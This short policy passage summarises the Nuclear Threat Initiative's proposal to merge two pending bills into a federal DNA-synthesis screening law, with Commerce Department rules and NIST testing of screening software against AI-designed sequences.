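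The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every DNA supplier in the American market. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test order-screening software against sequences designed by AI. This would give a federal agency the authority to update the definition of a dangerous DNA order on a regular schedule. No federal agency currently has that authority for the definition of a covered model.
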